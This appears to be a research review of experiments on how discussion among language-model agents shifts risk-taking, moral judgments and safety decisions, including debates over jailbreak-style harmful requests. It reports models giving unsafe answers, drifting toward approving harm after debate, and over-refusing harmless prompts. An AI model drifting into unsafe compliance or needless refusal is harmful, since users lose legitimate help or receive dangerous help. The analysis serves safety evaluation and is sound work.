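Newer models produced something closer to polarization in a competitive game. In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026) had six models play Texas Hold'em, first at tables with six copies of the same model and then at tables with one copy of each. GPT-5.4 was the boldest among its own copies, entering about 45% of hands, and it entered and raised more at the mixed tables. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most cautious among its own copies and became more cautious at the mixed tables. Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.6 Plus and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro didn't change significantly.

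Rong and colleagues describe this as consistent with a form of social polarization, but sensible poker play would produce much the same pattern. When GPT-5.4 moved to a mixed table, its opponents changed from five aggressive players to a more timid group, against whom betting more tends to be profitable. Its share of hands won rose from 17% to 31%. Gemini went from timid opponents to more aggressive ones, which is a good reason to fold weak hands. The models were also competing against each other and had no joint decision to make.

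An older study found something closer to a risky shift after discussion. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) used a wargame about a US-China crisis near Taiwan that 214 national security experts had also played. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o either stated directly what a team of players would do or first wrote out the team's discussion. Their choices were more aggressive when they wrote the discussion first, which brought the choices of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to those of the experts.

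Part of that increase may come from the scoring. Lamparth and colleagues subtracted the number of de-escalatory actions from the number of aggressive ones, and writing a discussion led the models to choose more actions in total. A team that goes from four aggressive and two de-escalatory actions to six and three raises its score from 2 to 3, even though the ratio stays the same. But passive choices, such as holding fire at all costs, also became less common as the discussions grew longer, so the models probably changed the kinds of actions they chose too.

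This probably does not count as deliberation. One model wrote every player's lines, and the players hardly ever disagreed, which Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". Describing all the players as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change their decisions. The result suggests that a single model becomes more aggressive when it writes at length before choosing. It is weaker evidence that separate agents push one another toward risk.

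### More money for a failing project

People often keep funding a failing project because they have already spent so much on it, which psychologists call escalation of commitment. Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, tested OpenAI's o4-mini with a standard exercise in which a finance executive has invested $10 million in one of a company's two divisions. That division has done badly, and the executive must now divide another $20 million between them.

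When o4-mini worked alone, it favored cutting losses. In 500 runs where it had made the original investment itself, it gave the failing division an average of $4.65 million and never more than $8 million. In another 500 runs, it advised an executive who wanted to reinvest in a failing division, and it never supported the plan.

Barkett and colleagues then ran 500 trials in which two agents exchanged three rounds of messages before the decision. When the agents were peers who decided jointly, the reported escalation rate was 99.2% (249 of 251 trials). When one agent decided as vice-president and the other advised as an assistant, the rate was 46.2% (115 of 249). The solo results are amounts of money, so they can't be compared exactly with these rates. If escalation means giving the failing division more than half the money, the solo rate was zero.

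The reported figures behind this apparently enormous effect of deliberation are inconsistent. The average share of the money that went to the consumer products division appears as 0.462 for the hierarchies and 0.992 for the peers, the same digits as the escalation rates. Those shares would average about 0.73 overall, but the reported overall average is 0.487.

It is also possible that the paper reversed the two outcomes. It says each condition would have had about 68 cases of escalation if hierarchy made no difference. But there were 364 cases in total, so the expected number is about 182 per condition, and 68 is the expected number of runs without escalation. This may be a slip in the text. If the labels were reversed, however, peers would have escalated in fewer than 1% of runs and hierarchies in about 54%. The discussion section describes the model's decisions as rational in this experiment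 as well as the solo ones, which is hard to reconcile with a 99.2% escalation rate among peers. The abstract clearly reports more escalation among peers, so the reversal is only a possibility, but somebody should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the result.

Even if the figures are right, the messages may not have caused the escalation. In another test, Barkett and colleagues told an o4-mini agent that it had championed a declining division for over twenty years, that its stock options depended on the division, and that it was getting divorced and had a child's tuition to pay. Working alone, the agent gave the division an average of 69% of a $50 million budget. Role descriptions can therefore produce escalation by themselves. A better experiment would compare agents given the same roles with and without messages.

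Escalation is also an imperfect measure of risk-taking. The executive must spend the whole $20 million on the two divisions, so there is no safe option such as keeping the cash. A pair that keeps funding the failing division may be doing so out of stubbornness rather than a willingness to take risks.

### A chair who decides

When one agent makes the final decision, its persona can affect the outcome more than anything the other agents contribute. *Consistent but Biased* (Bai, Zhang and Wang, 2026) simulated a spine surgery department where seven agents discussed 20 published cases of degenerative cervical myelopathy, in which worn structures in the neck compress the spinal cord. The agents' case reports and risk assessments were identical in every run. Only the instructions for the chair, who made the decision, and the deputy changed. The chair and deputy both ran on DeepSeek V4 Pro.

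The department decided each case three times with each type of chair. The last column shows how often all three decisions would match if each were drawn at random using the overall decision rates for that type of chair.

| Chair's persona | Operate now | Surgery intended, now or later | All three decisions match | Matches expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 100% | 50% | 25% |
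| Consultative | 52% | 100% | 40% | 25% |
| Autocratic | 93% | 100% | 85% | 81% |
| Avoidant | 2% | 88% | 90% | 86% |

The autocratic chair shifted the department toward operating immediately, and the avoidant chair shifted it toward ordering more tests first. The consultative chair made little difference. Nearly every decision still led to surgery, so the personas mostly changed its timing. It isn't obvious which timing is safer, because an unnecessary operation and weeks of testing while the spinal cord stays compressed are both dangerous. Bai and colleagues use "bias" to mean a shift away from the decisions made under a chair without a persona, and they don't treat any decision as the correct one.

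Some of the effect came from the chairs following their instructions, which told the avoidant chair to magnify risks and look for further evidence and the autocratic chair to decide quickly. Bai and colleagues therefore wrote a second version that described only personality, such as an anxious chair who worries about blame, without mentioning surgery or tests. The autocratic chair still chose to operate immediately in 77.5% of runs, and the avoidant chair in 15%. The effect was in the same direction when GPT-5.6 Terra played the chair and deputy on ten of the cases. The autocratic chair then chose immediate surgery in 80% of runs, the chair without a persona in 50% and the avoidant chair in none.

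Repeated runs could badly mislead a hospital checking the system's reliability. The autocratic and avoidant chairs gave the same decision in all three runs far more often than the chair without a persona, but mainly because they gave nearly every patient the same answer. Their agreement was about four percentage points above chance, compared with 25 points for the chair without a persona. The autocratic chair hesitated on just three cases, and the chair without a persona never operated immediately on any of them. This looks like a threshold shift, in which the chair ranks patients in roughly the same order but requires less evidence to operate.

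A chair can give consistent answers and still overlook a possible diagnosis, as one case shows. A 75-year-old man had trouble walking, and his scans suggested both a compressed spinal cord and hydrocephalus, a build-up of fluid in the brain. The chair without a persona reached three different conclusions in three runs: surgery, conservative care and more tests. The autocratic chair chose the same neck operation every time and never mentioned the hydrocephalus. The patient's real doctors performed that operation first. His walking kept getting worse over the following year, and he then had a shunt fitted to drain the fluid.

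The consultative chair provides the best evidence on whether longer discussion itself changes the decision. It used an average of 1.85 rounds, compared with 1.07 for the chair without a persona, and heard nearly twice as many objections from the deputy. It chose immediate surgery only 5 percentage points less often, and the true difference could be anywhere from 20 points less often to 12 points more often. The personality-only version chose it 17 points less often, which could also be due to chance. A modest drift toward caution is still possible, particularly in the six borderline cases, where the consultative chair chose immediate surgery in 28% of runs and the chair without a persona in 56%. But Bai and colleagues didn't ask the chair for a decision before the meeting, so they couldn't measure how much the discussion changed its decision.

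## Shifts in moral judgments

The clearest report of agents becoming more permissive after discussion comes from moral dilemmas. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, copies of a model discussed stories in which somebody harms one person to benefit others, and afterwards judged the harm more acceptable than the same model did alone. This happened with all six models, so the shift is probably real for these models and stories. Its cause is much less clear. Also, approving of the harm is not always the permissive answer.

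In the stories, the best overall outcome conflicts with a moral norm, such as the rule against killing. A judgment is called utilitarian if it favors the best outcome and deontological if it follows the norm. *Moral-Dilemma Judgments*, by Gawronski, Ng and Dale, reviews the research on how people choose between the two.

### Six models, six rounds

In one story, a doctor knows that a patient plans to infect others with a deadly disease and has no legal way to stop it. In the "personal" version, the doctor considers poisoning the patient. In the "impersonal" version, the doctor considers pressing a hospital override that would automatically end the patient's life. The model rates the decision from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable), with 4 as neutral.

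Solo models wrote one argument and gave one rating. In the group condition, two or three copies of a model talked for six rounds and then each wrote a private argument with a final rating. The researchers compared these private ratings with the solo ones, so no voting rule could have produced the difference.

The shift is measured in logits, the logarithm of the odds. It averaged 0.31 across all dilemmas, which multiplies the odds of a rating above any given point by about 1.4. The shift was 0.64 for personal dilemmas but −0.02, effectively zero, for impersonal ones. The table gives the reported estimates for each model, and the last column applies them to an invented example in which 20% of solo ratings are 5 or higher.

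| Model | Shift (logits) | Group ratings of 5 or higher in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.65 | 57% |
| Qwen3 32B | 1.23 | 46% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.80 | 36% |
| QwQ 32B | 0.69 | 33% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.68 | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.57 | 31% |

GPT-4.1 shifted only in groups of three or more. But larger groups didn't generally shift more than smaller ones. The pooled estimate for personal dilemmas was 0.74 for pairs and 0.55 for triads. All six models are well behind the leading models of late 2026.

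The standard errors are small (below 0.2), but the estimates come from many ratings of only 32 personal dilemmas, and the analysis assumed that discussion shifts the ratings of every dilemma by the same amount. We can therefore be more confident about these dilemmas than about new ones.

### Time to think and pressure to agree

Models might become more accepting in group discussions simply because six rounds give them far more room to reason than one solo answer does. The researchers tested this with a "self-debate", in which a single model repeatedly criticised and revised its own reasoning. Their conference poster describes the test but gives no result. An unsigned online summary of *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* reports no significant shift but gives no figures. If that is right, longer reasoning alone doesn't explain the effect, although the test could have missed a moderate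 shift if it was small.

The group prompt also told agents that the goal was to reach a consensus, and no group discussed the dilemmas without that instruction. Pressure to agree should bring ratings closer together, but it gives agents no obvious reason to move up rather than down. It could still contribute to a shift if agents concede more easily in one direction. Persuasive-arguments theory predicts a shift toward acceptance if the copies share an objection to killing but think of different excuses for it.

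One discussion that the researchers printed fits this account only at first. In the dilemma, an enemy doctor will kill one of a parent's two children in an experiment, and the parent may choose which. If the parent refuses, the doctor will kill both. Two agents first rated choosing a child at 2 and 3. They discussed coercion and the wish to save at least one child, and by the second round, when one agent praised the choice as "moral resilience", their ratings were 4 and 5. Later messages mostly repeated these points, yet both ratings reached 6, and one agent gave a 7 in private. The prompt repeated the story at every turn, so the shift didn't come from the loss of facts that Wan and colleagues found in ethical discussions. The agents seem to have treated repetition and mutual praise as further reasons. This is only one example, and the researchers may have chosen it because the shift was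 so large.

Pairs of agents with assigned moral outlooks provide a check that doesn't depend on solo answers. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* reports that ratings rose by 0.38 between the first round and the end when both agents were instructed to reason deontologically, and fell by 0.32 when one was instructed to reason deontologically and the other as a utilitarian. Discussion can evidently move judgments either way, depending on who takes part. A pull toward the model's own prior would explain both results if that prior lies between the two starting points, but it wouldn't explain why copies without assigned outlooks moved away from their usual solo answer.

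Pairs of different models shifted toward the norm by 0.30, while pairs of identical models shifted toward utilitarian answers by 0.29. For pairs of different-sized models, the poster lists a shift of +1.40, which should mean the group became more utilitarian, but the online summary describes a reversal toward the norm. Given this conflict, it is too early for developers to rely on mixing model sizes as a remedy.

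### Toward the midpoint

When rating personal dilemmas alone, every model leaned toward condemning the harm, with averages from 2.66 for GPT-4.1 to 3.56 for QwQ, below the neutral point of 4. In groups, their ratings rose, which moved them toward neutral, at least at first. Group polarization would have made the judgments stricter, because it pushes members further in the direction they already lean.

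The shift might therefore be partly a move toward moderation. Discussion may lead agents to acknowledge both sides and choose a less extreme number. That would also explain why ratings of impersonal dilemmas didn't change, if solo ratings of them were already near the middle. The printed discussion doesn't fit this explanation, because its ratings went well past 4. To test it, researchers could look separately at the dilemmas that solo models rate above 4. Those ratings should fall if agents are moderating and rise if there is a general utilitarian shift.

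Whether the shift is excessive also depends on the models' low starting point. The LessWrong post *Do no harm? Navigating and nudging AI moral choices* reports that Llama 3.1 and 3.3 70B, when asked alone, were much less willing than people to accept harming someone as a means to a good end. A Llama group that becomes more accepting of such harm could therefore be moving closer to ordinary human opinion, though neither human opinion nor a model's first answer is necessarily the right standard.

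### Why the ratings rose

The researchers used the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale to separate two attitudes that can each lead to utilitarian answers. Impartial beneficence is equal concern for everyone's welfare, whether they are strangers or family. Instrumental harm is the willingness to hurt someone for the greater good. The table shows the reported differences between groups and solo models.

| Model | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
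|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | −0.27 | 3.35 |
| GPT-4.1 | −1.15 | 1.67 |
| Llama 3.3 | −5.36 | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5 | −0.23 | 1.43 |
| Qwen3 | 0.12 | −0.43 |
| QwQ | −0.77 | 2.61 |

The heading labels these contrasts as group versus solo, so a negative number should mean that groups scored lower. On that reading, most groups accepted more harm and became less impartial. But the text reports a significant pooled increase in impartial beneficence, and the poster describes GPT-4.1's groups as more "beneficence-oriented".

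Reversing every sign would fix this conflict but create another, because groups would then have become less willing to accept instrumental harm in a study where they accepted direct harm more readily. Reversing only the beneficence column would fit the researchers' text, but one table would then use two sign conventions. This is possible, because they describe estimates of both +0.33 and −0.36 as utilitarian boosts for the same kind of dilemma. The increased acceptance of instrumental harm is fairly credible, since it matches both the heading and the main result. The direction of the change in impartial beneficence remains unknown.

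They also used dilemmas from the CNI model, named for consequences, norms and inaction. An ordinary dilemma can't separate these influences, because accepting the harm means favoring the outcome, breaking the norm and choosing to act all at once. In the CNI model, a person follows the consequences with probability C. Otherwise, they follow the norm with probability N. If they follow neither, they choose inaction with probability I. The probability of accepting a harmful act that has the best outcome is therefore

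C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

The table below uses invented values. Each change raises acceptance of beneficial harm from 44% to 56%, but the effects on the other kinds of dilemma differ.

| Change | Acting helps and respects the norm | Acting helps but breaks the norm | Acting does net harm and breaks the norm | The norm requires acting, but acting does net harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point (C 0.30, N 0.50, I 0.60) | 79% | 44% | 14% | 49% |
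| More weight on consequences (C 0.45) | 84% | 56% | 11% | 39% |
| Less weight on norms (N 0.07) | 61% | 56% | 26% | 31% |
| Less preference for inaction (I 0.26) | 91% | 56% | 26% | 61% |

The cause of the shift matters a lot for safety. A group that pays more attention to consequences accepts more beneficial harm and slightly less pointless harm, as if it had become better at telling the two apart. A group that cares less about norms or becomes readier to act accepts nearly twice as much pointless harm, which resembles a more permissive threshold for accepting harm in general.

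Across all six models, the only significant change was higher approval of acting in dilemmas where the action both helped and respected the norm. The researchers interpret this as greater attention to consequences. But approval would also rise if the groups cared more about norms or were less inclined toward inaction, so the cause is unclear from this result. The result also doesn't show that groups became more willing to break norms.

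The explanations for individual models are no more certain. An earlier version of the paper attributed Qwen3's shift to a general willingness to violate norms, while the poster attributes it to a preference for action. In a separate set of dilemmas about acting and failing to act, Qwen2.5 groups became less utilitarian about action. The estimates for Qwen3 and QwQ on those action dilemmas are identical to the last digit, which looks like a copying error.

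### The same shift in people

Anita Keshmirian, who led the language-model study, had earlier run a similar experiment with people. Groups of four or five judged dilemmas privately, then together, then privately again. Marginal Revolution's *Many heads are more utilitarian than one* (2021) reports that the groups' joint judgments were more utilitarian than their members' private ones, but that the discussion didn't change what members thought privately.

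Unlike the human participants' private ratings, the language models' private ratings did shift. Their result is therefore closer to a change of opinion than to the choice shift seen in the human groups' verdicts. However, "private" may mean less for a model, because its prompt contained the whole discussion, including its own earlier ratings. The final rating could have stayed high simply because the model's output tended to be consistent with its earlier text.

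The human groups were also less stressed than individuals after judging the dilemmas. Sharing responsibility may make it easier to endorse something distressing. Researchers once explained the risky shift in a similar way, as a diffusion of responsibility. Keshmirian's doctoral thesis also considers the effects of deliberation itself and of people's social motives.

*Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups* (Rokosz, Białek and colleagues, 2025) used a computational model to test whether consequences, norms or reluctance to act caused the human shift. According to the poster, groups were more sensitive to consequences than individuals, while their sensitivity to norms and reluctance to act were roughly the same. Stress may still play a role, because calmer people might find it easier to think about consequences.

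The change in the models' arguments looks similar to the fall in human stress. An automated classifier labeled 39% of solo arguments as expressing disgust, compared with 19% of group arguments, and neutral arguments rose from 37% to 51%. These labels describe the tone of the text and don't show that the agents felt calmer. A second classifier labeled 12% of solo arguments as expressing approval, compared with 33% of group arguments. Some of that approval was probably for the other agent, since agents in the printed discussion often began by praising each other's analysis.

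### Approving harm and permitting it

Within a single dilemma, accepting the harm is the permissive answer, but a shift toward it may not be excessive. In the story about the two children, the parent's choice saves one child and leaves the other no worse off, since that child would have died anyway. An agent that moves from 2 to 6 on this story may have recognized a good reason for an exception. The same shift on the story about the poisoned patient would be more worrying, especially in a medical assistant.

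A rating of acceptability also doesn't show whether the rater considers the act required. *Compromising on Moral Issues* describes two studies of human groups in which people rated the utilitarian and deontological options separately, each for both acceptability and requiredness. Someone might find it equally acceptable for the doctor to poison the patient or to refuse, but an agent that considers the poisoning required is much more dangerous.

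Utilitarian judgment doesn't necessarily make an agent more compliant with users either. An agent that puts the greater good first might help a user who offers a noble reason for harming someone. But it might also refuse to help with a profitable but polluting project, or break a user's confidence to protect others. The agents in this study only rated how acceptable a decision was, so their ratings can't show which requests for help they would grant or refuse.

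### Blame in everyday disputes

Everyday disputes are closer to what people ask chatbots for advice about. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, took 1,000 posts from the Reddit community "Am I the Asshole", where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They selected posts on which commenters disagreed most. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debated whether the poster, the other party, both or neither was at fault, or whether the post left out too much to decide. A debate ended when the models agreed or after four rounds.

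In the simultaneous protocol, which follows the usual debate procedure, GPT-4.1 rarely changed its verdict. It and Gemini initially disagreed on 464 posts, and GPT-4.1 changed its verdict on six while Gemini changed on 412. In debates between GPT-4.1 and Claude, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict on 31 posts and Claude on 282. Claude and Gemini changed their verdicts about equally often when debating each other, on 341 and 333 posts respectively.

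The direction in which blame shifted depended on which models were debating. GPT-4.1 usually blamed only the other party, and debating it moved the other models toward that verdict, which clears the writer. In these debates, Gemini most often switched from blaming the writer to blaming the other party, and Claude from blaming both to blaming only the other party. When Claude and Gemini debated each other, they often settled on blaming both, with Gemini most often moving from blaming the writer and Claude from blaming the other party.

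When a group clears the user of blame, it is lenient toward the user and harsh toward someone who isn't there to respond. The verdict may also encourage the user to keep behaving badly. We can call the shift permissive only if we specify whose behavior the group is permitting.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen also had each model judge posts on its own, three times per post. The table shows how often each model blamed only the other party when it judged on its own and in the first round of a simultaneous debate, before it had read any messages from its partner.

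| Model | Alone | First round of debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75–77% | 79–85% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51–53% | 55–56% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26–27% | 51–52% |

The debate prompt nearly doubled Gemini's rate without any discussion. A researcher who compared solo verdicts with final ones would have wrongly attributed this change to the other model's arguments. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* could have the same problem, because its main comparison is between solo ratings and ratings given after a discussion that used different prompts.

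### Speaking order

In the turn-by-turn protocol, the second model reads the first model's verdict before giving its own. This made GPT-4.1 far more likely to agree. When Claude went first, nearly 90% of their debates ended in agreement in the first round, compared with only 40% when GPT-4.1 went first. The two models agreed on 66% of posts when neither saw the other's answer, so reading GPT-4.1's verdict may have made Claude more likely to disagree.

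Sachdeva and van Nuenen measured these tendencies with a statistical model that accounts for the verdicts each AI model tends to give and for differences between posts. The table shows how much various earlier verdicts multiply the odds that an AI model will give the same verdict, where 1 means no effect.

| Model | Its own verdict in the last round | Each verdict from others in earlier rounds | Each verdict from others earlier in the same round |
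|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.31 | 1.30 | 9.20 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.39 | 1.47 | 1.03 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.76 | 0.99 | 5.21 |

If GPT-4.1 would otherwise blame both parties 20% of the time, the probability rises to about 70% when another model has just done so in the same round. For Claude, it would rise from 20% to only about 21%. Allowing the effects to interact improved the fit and made most of these figures smaller, but the differences between the models changed little.

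GPT-4.1's behavior appears to change with the debate format, probably because the format determines whether it has already given a verdict. In a simultaneous debate, it gives a verdict before reading anyone else's and then sticks to it. When it speaks second, it has no earlier verdict to defend. Mao and colleagues' remedy for unsafe advice similarly made the arbiter commit to an answer before reading the debate. If the later members of a safety committee behaved like GPT-4.1, a strict first speaker would make the group more cautious, and a lenient one would make it more permissive.

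Three-way debates nearly always ended in agreement, but speaking order affected the verdict. When GPT-4.1 spoke first and Claude last, the group blamed only the other party in over 70% of disputes. This effect disappeared when Claude spoke second. DeepSeek-V3.2 was less likely to follow earlier speakers, with about half the usual odds of giving a verdict that another model had just given in the same round.

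The models' reasons converged along with their verdicts. When models that had first disagreed reached agreement, the overlap in the values they cited rose by 30% to 60%, and Claude and Gemini often adopted GPT-4.1's appeals to personal boundaries and autonomy. These appeals may have persuaded Claude and Gemini, or the two models may have adopted GPT-4.1's verdict first and then repeated its reasons.

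Sachdeva and van Nuenen's standard prompt put finding the correct verdict above reaching consensus. When they made the two goals equally important in simultaneous debates, all three models changed their verdicts more often, especially GPT-4.1. Agreement increased for two of the three pairs, although the researchers write that it did not. The share of debates without agreement fell from 17.4% to 7.3% for GPT-4.1 and Gemini, and from 9.4% to 6.2% for GPT-4.1 and Claude, while it rose slightly for Claude and Gemini. The consensus instruction in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* could therefore have enlarged the utilitarian shift by making agents more likely to change their judgments, even if it didn't determine the direction.

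## Shifts in safety decisions: refusing, flagging and approving

When language models debate how to answer harmful requests, their answers usually become safer. It is much less clear whether they also get better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, because few of the experiments include harmless requests. Teams of agents that divide up a job can instead miss dangers that a single agent would have caught. Whether safety improves or worsens seems to depend mostly on what the agents have been told to look for.

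### Debating harmful requests

*RedDebate* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2025) had groups of three models answer harmful requests, criticise one another's answers and answer again, for three rounds in all. One group was Mistral-7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-3.5-mini, and the other was Gemma-3-12B, Qwen3-8B and a small version of DeepSeek R1. All six are much less capable than the leading models of late 2026. Most of the results come from HarmBench, a set of direct requests for harmful help. The safety classifier LlamaGuard labelled every answer safe or unsafe.

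The table shows the share of answers that were unsafe. When there were several rounds, it counts answers from every round, including the first, so the share for final answers alone was probably lower.

| Procedure | Mistral, Llama and Phi | Gemma, Qwen and R1 |
|---|---|---|
| One answer each | 38.7% | 44.4% |
| Each model revises its own answer | 32.9% | 37.0% |
| Debate among equals | 28.8% | 34.7% |
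| Debate with one agent that attacks every answer and one that supports it | 24.9% | 36.4% |
| Debate with an agent that asks probing questions | 21.0% | 28.9% |

Voting can't explain why debates with a questioner produced safer answers. When Gemma, Qwen and R1 each gave three independent answers, 42.8% of the answers were unsafe. In 32.4% of cases, all three of a model's answers were unsafe, so even always picking the safest one would have produced unsafe answers more often than the debates did.

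However, being asked to think again explains much of the improvement. Models that revised their own answers without seeing any others achieved 59% of the first group's improvement from debate among equals and 76% of the second group's.

In the first group, Mistral's unsafe rate fell from 58.5% to 37.2% and Phi's from 35.7% to 27.9%, while Llama's, the lowest of the three, stayed at about 21%. Compromise alone doesn't explain this pattern, because averaging the agents' positions should have made Llama less safe. Safe answers evidently influenced unsafe ones more than the reverse.

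Some shifts toward permissiveness aren't visible in these totals. Llama and Phi often began with short, cautious replies, then gave unsafe ones as they elaborated or responded to the other agents. This happened most in the debates with an attacker and a supporter. The attacker challenged every answer, whether or not it was safe, so it could also have talked an agent out of a sensible refusal.

The direction of drift may also depend on safety training. When Asad and colleagues replaced Llama with its base version, which has not been trained to follow instructions, the unsafe rate rose from 33.8% in the first round to 43.3% in the second, then fell to 38.8% in the third. This fits the idea that discussion moves agents toward the model's prior, since a base model has not been trained to refuse. But the base model mostly ignored the other agents, so its answers may have changed for reasons unrelated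 to the debate.

### More rounds and stored lessons

Asad and colleagues also varied the number of rounds in debates among equals. In half of these tests, the agents could read lessons from earlier debates. Whenever a debate produced an unsafe answer, another model explained what had gone wrong, and the system showed that explanation to agents facing similar requests.

| Rounds | Unsafe answers, no lessons | Unsafe answers, with lessons |
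|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.8% | 16.5% |
| 2 | 31.5% | 13.3% |
| 3 | 28.9% | 11.7% |
| 4 | 29.6% | 18.0% |
| 5 | 26.4% | 18.4% |

With lessons, the rate of unsafe answers rises by more than half from three rounds to four, although the paper concludes that it levels off after three and that three rounds are enough. If both figures came from the same debates, 37% of the answers in the fourth round alone would have to be unsafe, which is as bad as having no lessons and no debate. More likely, the figures came from separate runs that stored different lessons, in which case we can't learn much from the table about what a fourth round does.

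Figures for each round are available for a group of larger models. Grok-4's unsafe rate fell from 5.5% to 1.5% to 0.5% over three rounds, and the full 685-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1's fell from 28.3% to 6.9% to 2.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 9.0% to 1.3% and stayed there. Most of the change came with the first exchange, as Ferreira and colleagues found for accuracy.

### Refusals of harmless requests

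All of these results concern harmful requests, so they can't show whether deliberation improves the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones or only lowers the threshold for refusing. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) argues for measuring over-refusal and harmful compliance together, and describes two over-refusal benchmarks, XSTest and OR-Bench. Both contain harmless prompts with alarming wording, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process.

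Asad and colleagues used XSTest only to compare agents with and without stored lessons. They did not report how often agents refused harmless prompts after a debate, so their results don't show whether the main finding is a threshold shift or better discrimination.

The stored lessons can be judged only roughly. The table covers two ways of storing them. In one, the system showed agents the written lessons and trained the models on them. In the other, it converted the lessons into rules that block matching requests before they reach the model.

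| Model | Lessons | Unsafe answers to harmful requests | Harmless prompts refused, wholly or partly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | None | 25.7% | 26.4% |
| Mistral | Text and training | 6.7% | 40.4% |
| Mistral | Blocking rules | 8.4% | 19.4% |
| Llama | None | 15.8% | 17.6% |
| Llama | Text and training | 4.1% | 14.4% |
| Llama | Blocking rules | 0.3% | 8.8% |
| Phi | None | 21.6% | 19.2% |
| Phi | Text and training | 7.4% | 27.2% |
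| Phi | Blocking rules | 2.0% | 19.5% |

If we count every safe answer to a harmful request as a refusal, text and training raised Mistral's d′ from about 1.3 to 1.7 and lowered its c from about 0 to −0.6. Mistral became somewhat better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones and much more inclined to refuse. Phi changed in the same way. These figures are approximate because agents answered the harmful requests in debates with a questioner but answered the harmless ones individually.

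The blocking rules look better still, but they can't be why Llama refused half as many harmless prompts as before, because they can only add refusals. The guardrail software may also have changed the prompt in some way.

### Debates about other models' replies

In many safety systems, the agents judge a reply written by another model. Content moderation uses a similar arrangement, and the survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) reports that agents acting as prosecutor, defender and judge make better decisions on ambiguous posts. It also notes that platforms want the first automated pass to miss as little as possible and the review of appeals to avoid punishing innocent users. The same shift in the threshold for flagging could therefore help at one stage and do harm at the other.

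Lin and colleagues tested their system of critic, defender and judge on about 12,000 chatbot replies to prompts meant to trick models into giving harmful help. Humans had labeled each reply, and many were safe because the trick had failed.

Lin and colleagues measured agreement with the human labels using Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. GPT-4o judging alone scored 0.763. Their system, running on the much smaller Qwen3-14B, gave these results:

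| Rounds of debate | κ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.571 |
| 1 | 0.696 |
| 2 | 0.714 |
| 3 | 0.735 |
| 4 | 0.726 |
| 5 | 0.722 |

Three rounds worked best, though one round produced three-quarters of the gain. The decline after the third round was small and may not hold for other goals, since all the replies were based on only 100 harmful goals. Debate probably helped more than extra computing alone would have. JailJudge, a rival system that combines several judges by voting, cost slightly more on the same model but scored only 0.558.

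The comparison with GPT-4o may be slightly unfair to the debate system. Human annotators rechecked a label only when it differed from GPT-4o's score, so their corrections could have moved the labels toward GPT-4o's scores but hardly ever away from them.

Lin and colleagues don't report whether the remaining errors were mostly false alarms or misses, and κ doesn't distinguish between them. Suppose 300 of 1,000 replies are harmful. A judge that misses 100 of them and raises no false alarms is far too permissive for most purposes, yet it has a κ of 0.74. A rather strict judge that catches all 300 but wrongly flags 124 of the 700 safe replies has the same κ. The rise in κ is good evidence that debate improved the judgments overall, but the threshold for flagging a reply could have moved in either direction. Lin and colleagues could settle this by publishing the two error rates, since the benchmark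 contains both safe and harmful replies.

In the same benchmark, Lin and colleagues found that one version of LlamaGuard agreed with the human labels hardly more often than chance (κ = 0.017). This raises a question about the debates on harmful requests, because Asad and colleagues relied on LlamaGuard. But they checked it against human labels on 315 answers from their own debates, and it was right 87% of the time. The classifier may be more accurate on plain harmful answers than on those produced by elaborate tricks.

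*Aetheria* (2025) describes a moderation system for text and images in which a lenient debater can argue that a strict judgment is oversensitive. A second round of debate raised precision, the share of flagged items that were harmful, from 0.820 to 0.828. With a third round, recall, the share of harmful items that were flagged, fell to 0.866. The paper suggests that excessive scrutiny led to over-refusal, but lower recall means that the system let more harmful items through. The reported scores imply that precision after three rounds was still about 0.827, so the system probably flagged slightly fewer harmful items and slightly fewer harmless ones, a small shift toward permissiveness.

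In *VeRA* (2026), debate made models clearly better at telling right answers from wrong ones in mathematics. The models judged 195 proposed answers to 58 problems. A single GPT-5.2 judge accepted an average of 24.7 wrong answers and rejected 27.7 right ones, while debate reduced these figures to 3.0 and 21.0. Discrimination (d′) rose from about 1.0 to 2.4. The system also became more reluctant to accept an answer, but that was a smaller part of the change. Debate used up to 25 model calls per answer and the single judge used only one, so a vote among 25 judges might have achieved some of the same gain.

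A panel's verdicts can shift substantially without discussion, depending on the rule for combining the judges' findings. *X-AgentRed* (2026) used two models, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, to judge whether AI agents had caused harm in a set of test scenarios. When the agent was GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 found harm in 46.0% of scenarios and GPT-5.6 in 23.6%. Using these same findings, the panel's rate was 50.0% if one judge's finding of harm was enough and 19.6% if both judges had to find harm.

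### When nobody checks the whole system

In a debate, every agent sees the possible harm, whereas agents that divide up a job may never see it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on tasks where safety conflicted with a business goal. It used five Claude models, the most capable of which was Mythos Preview.

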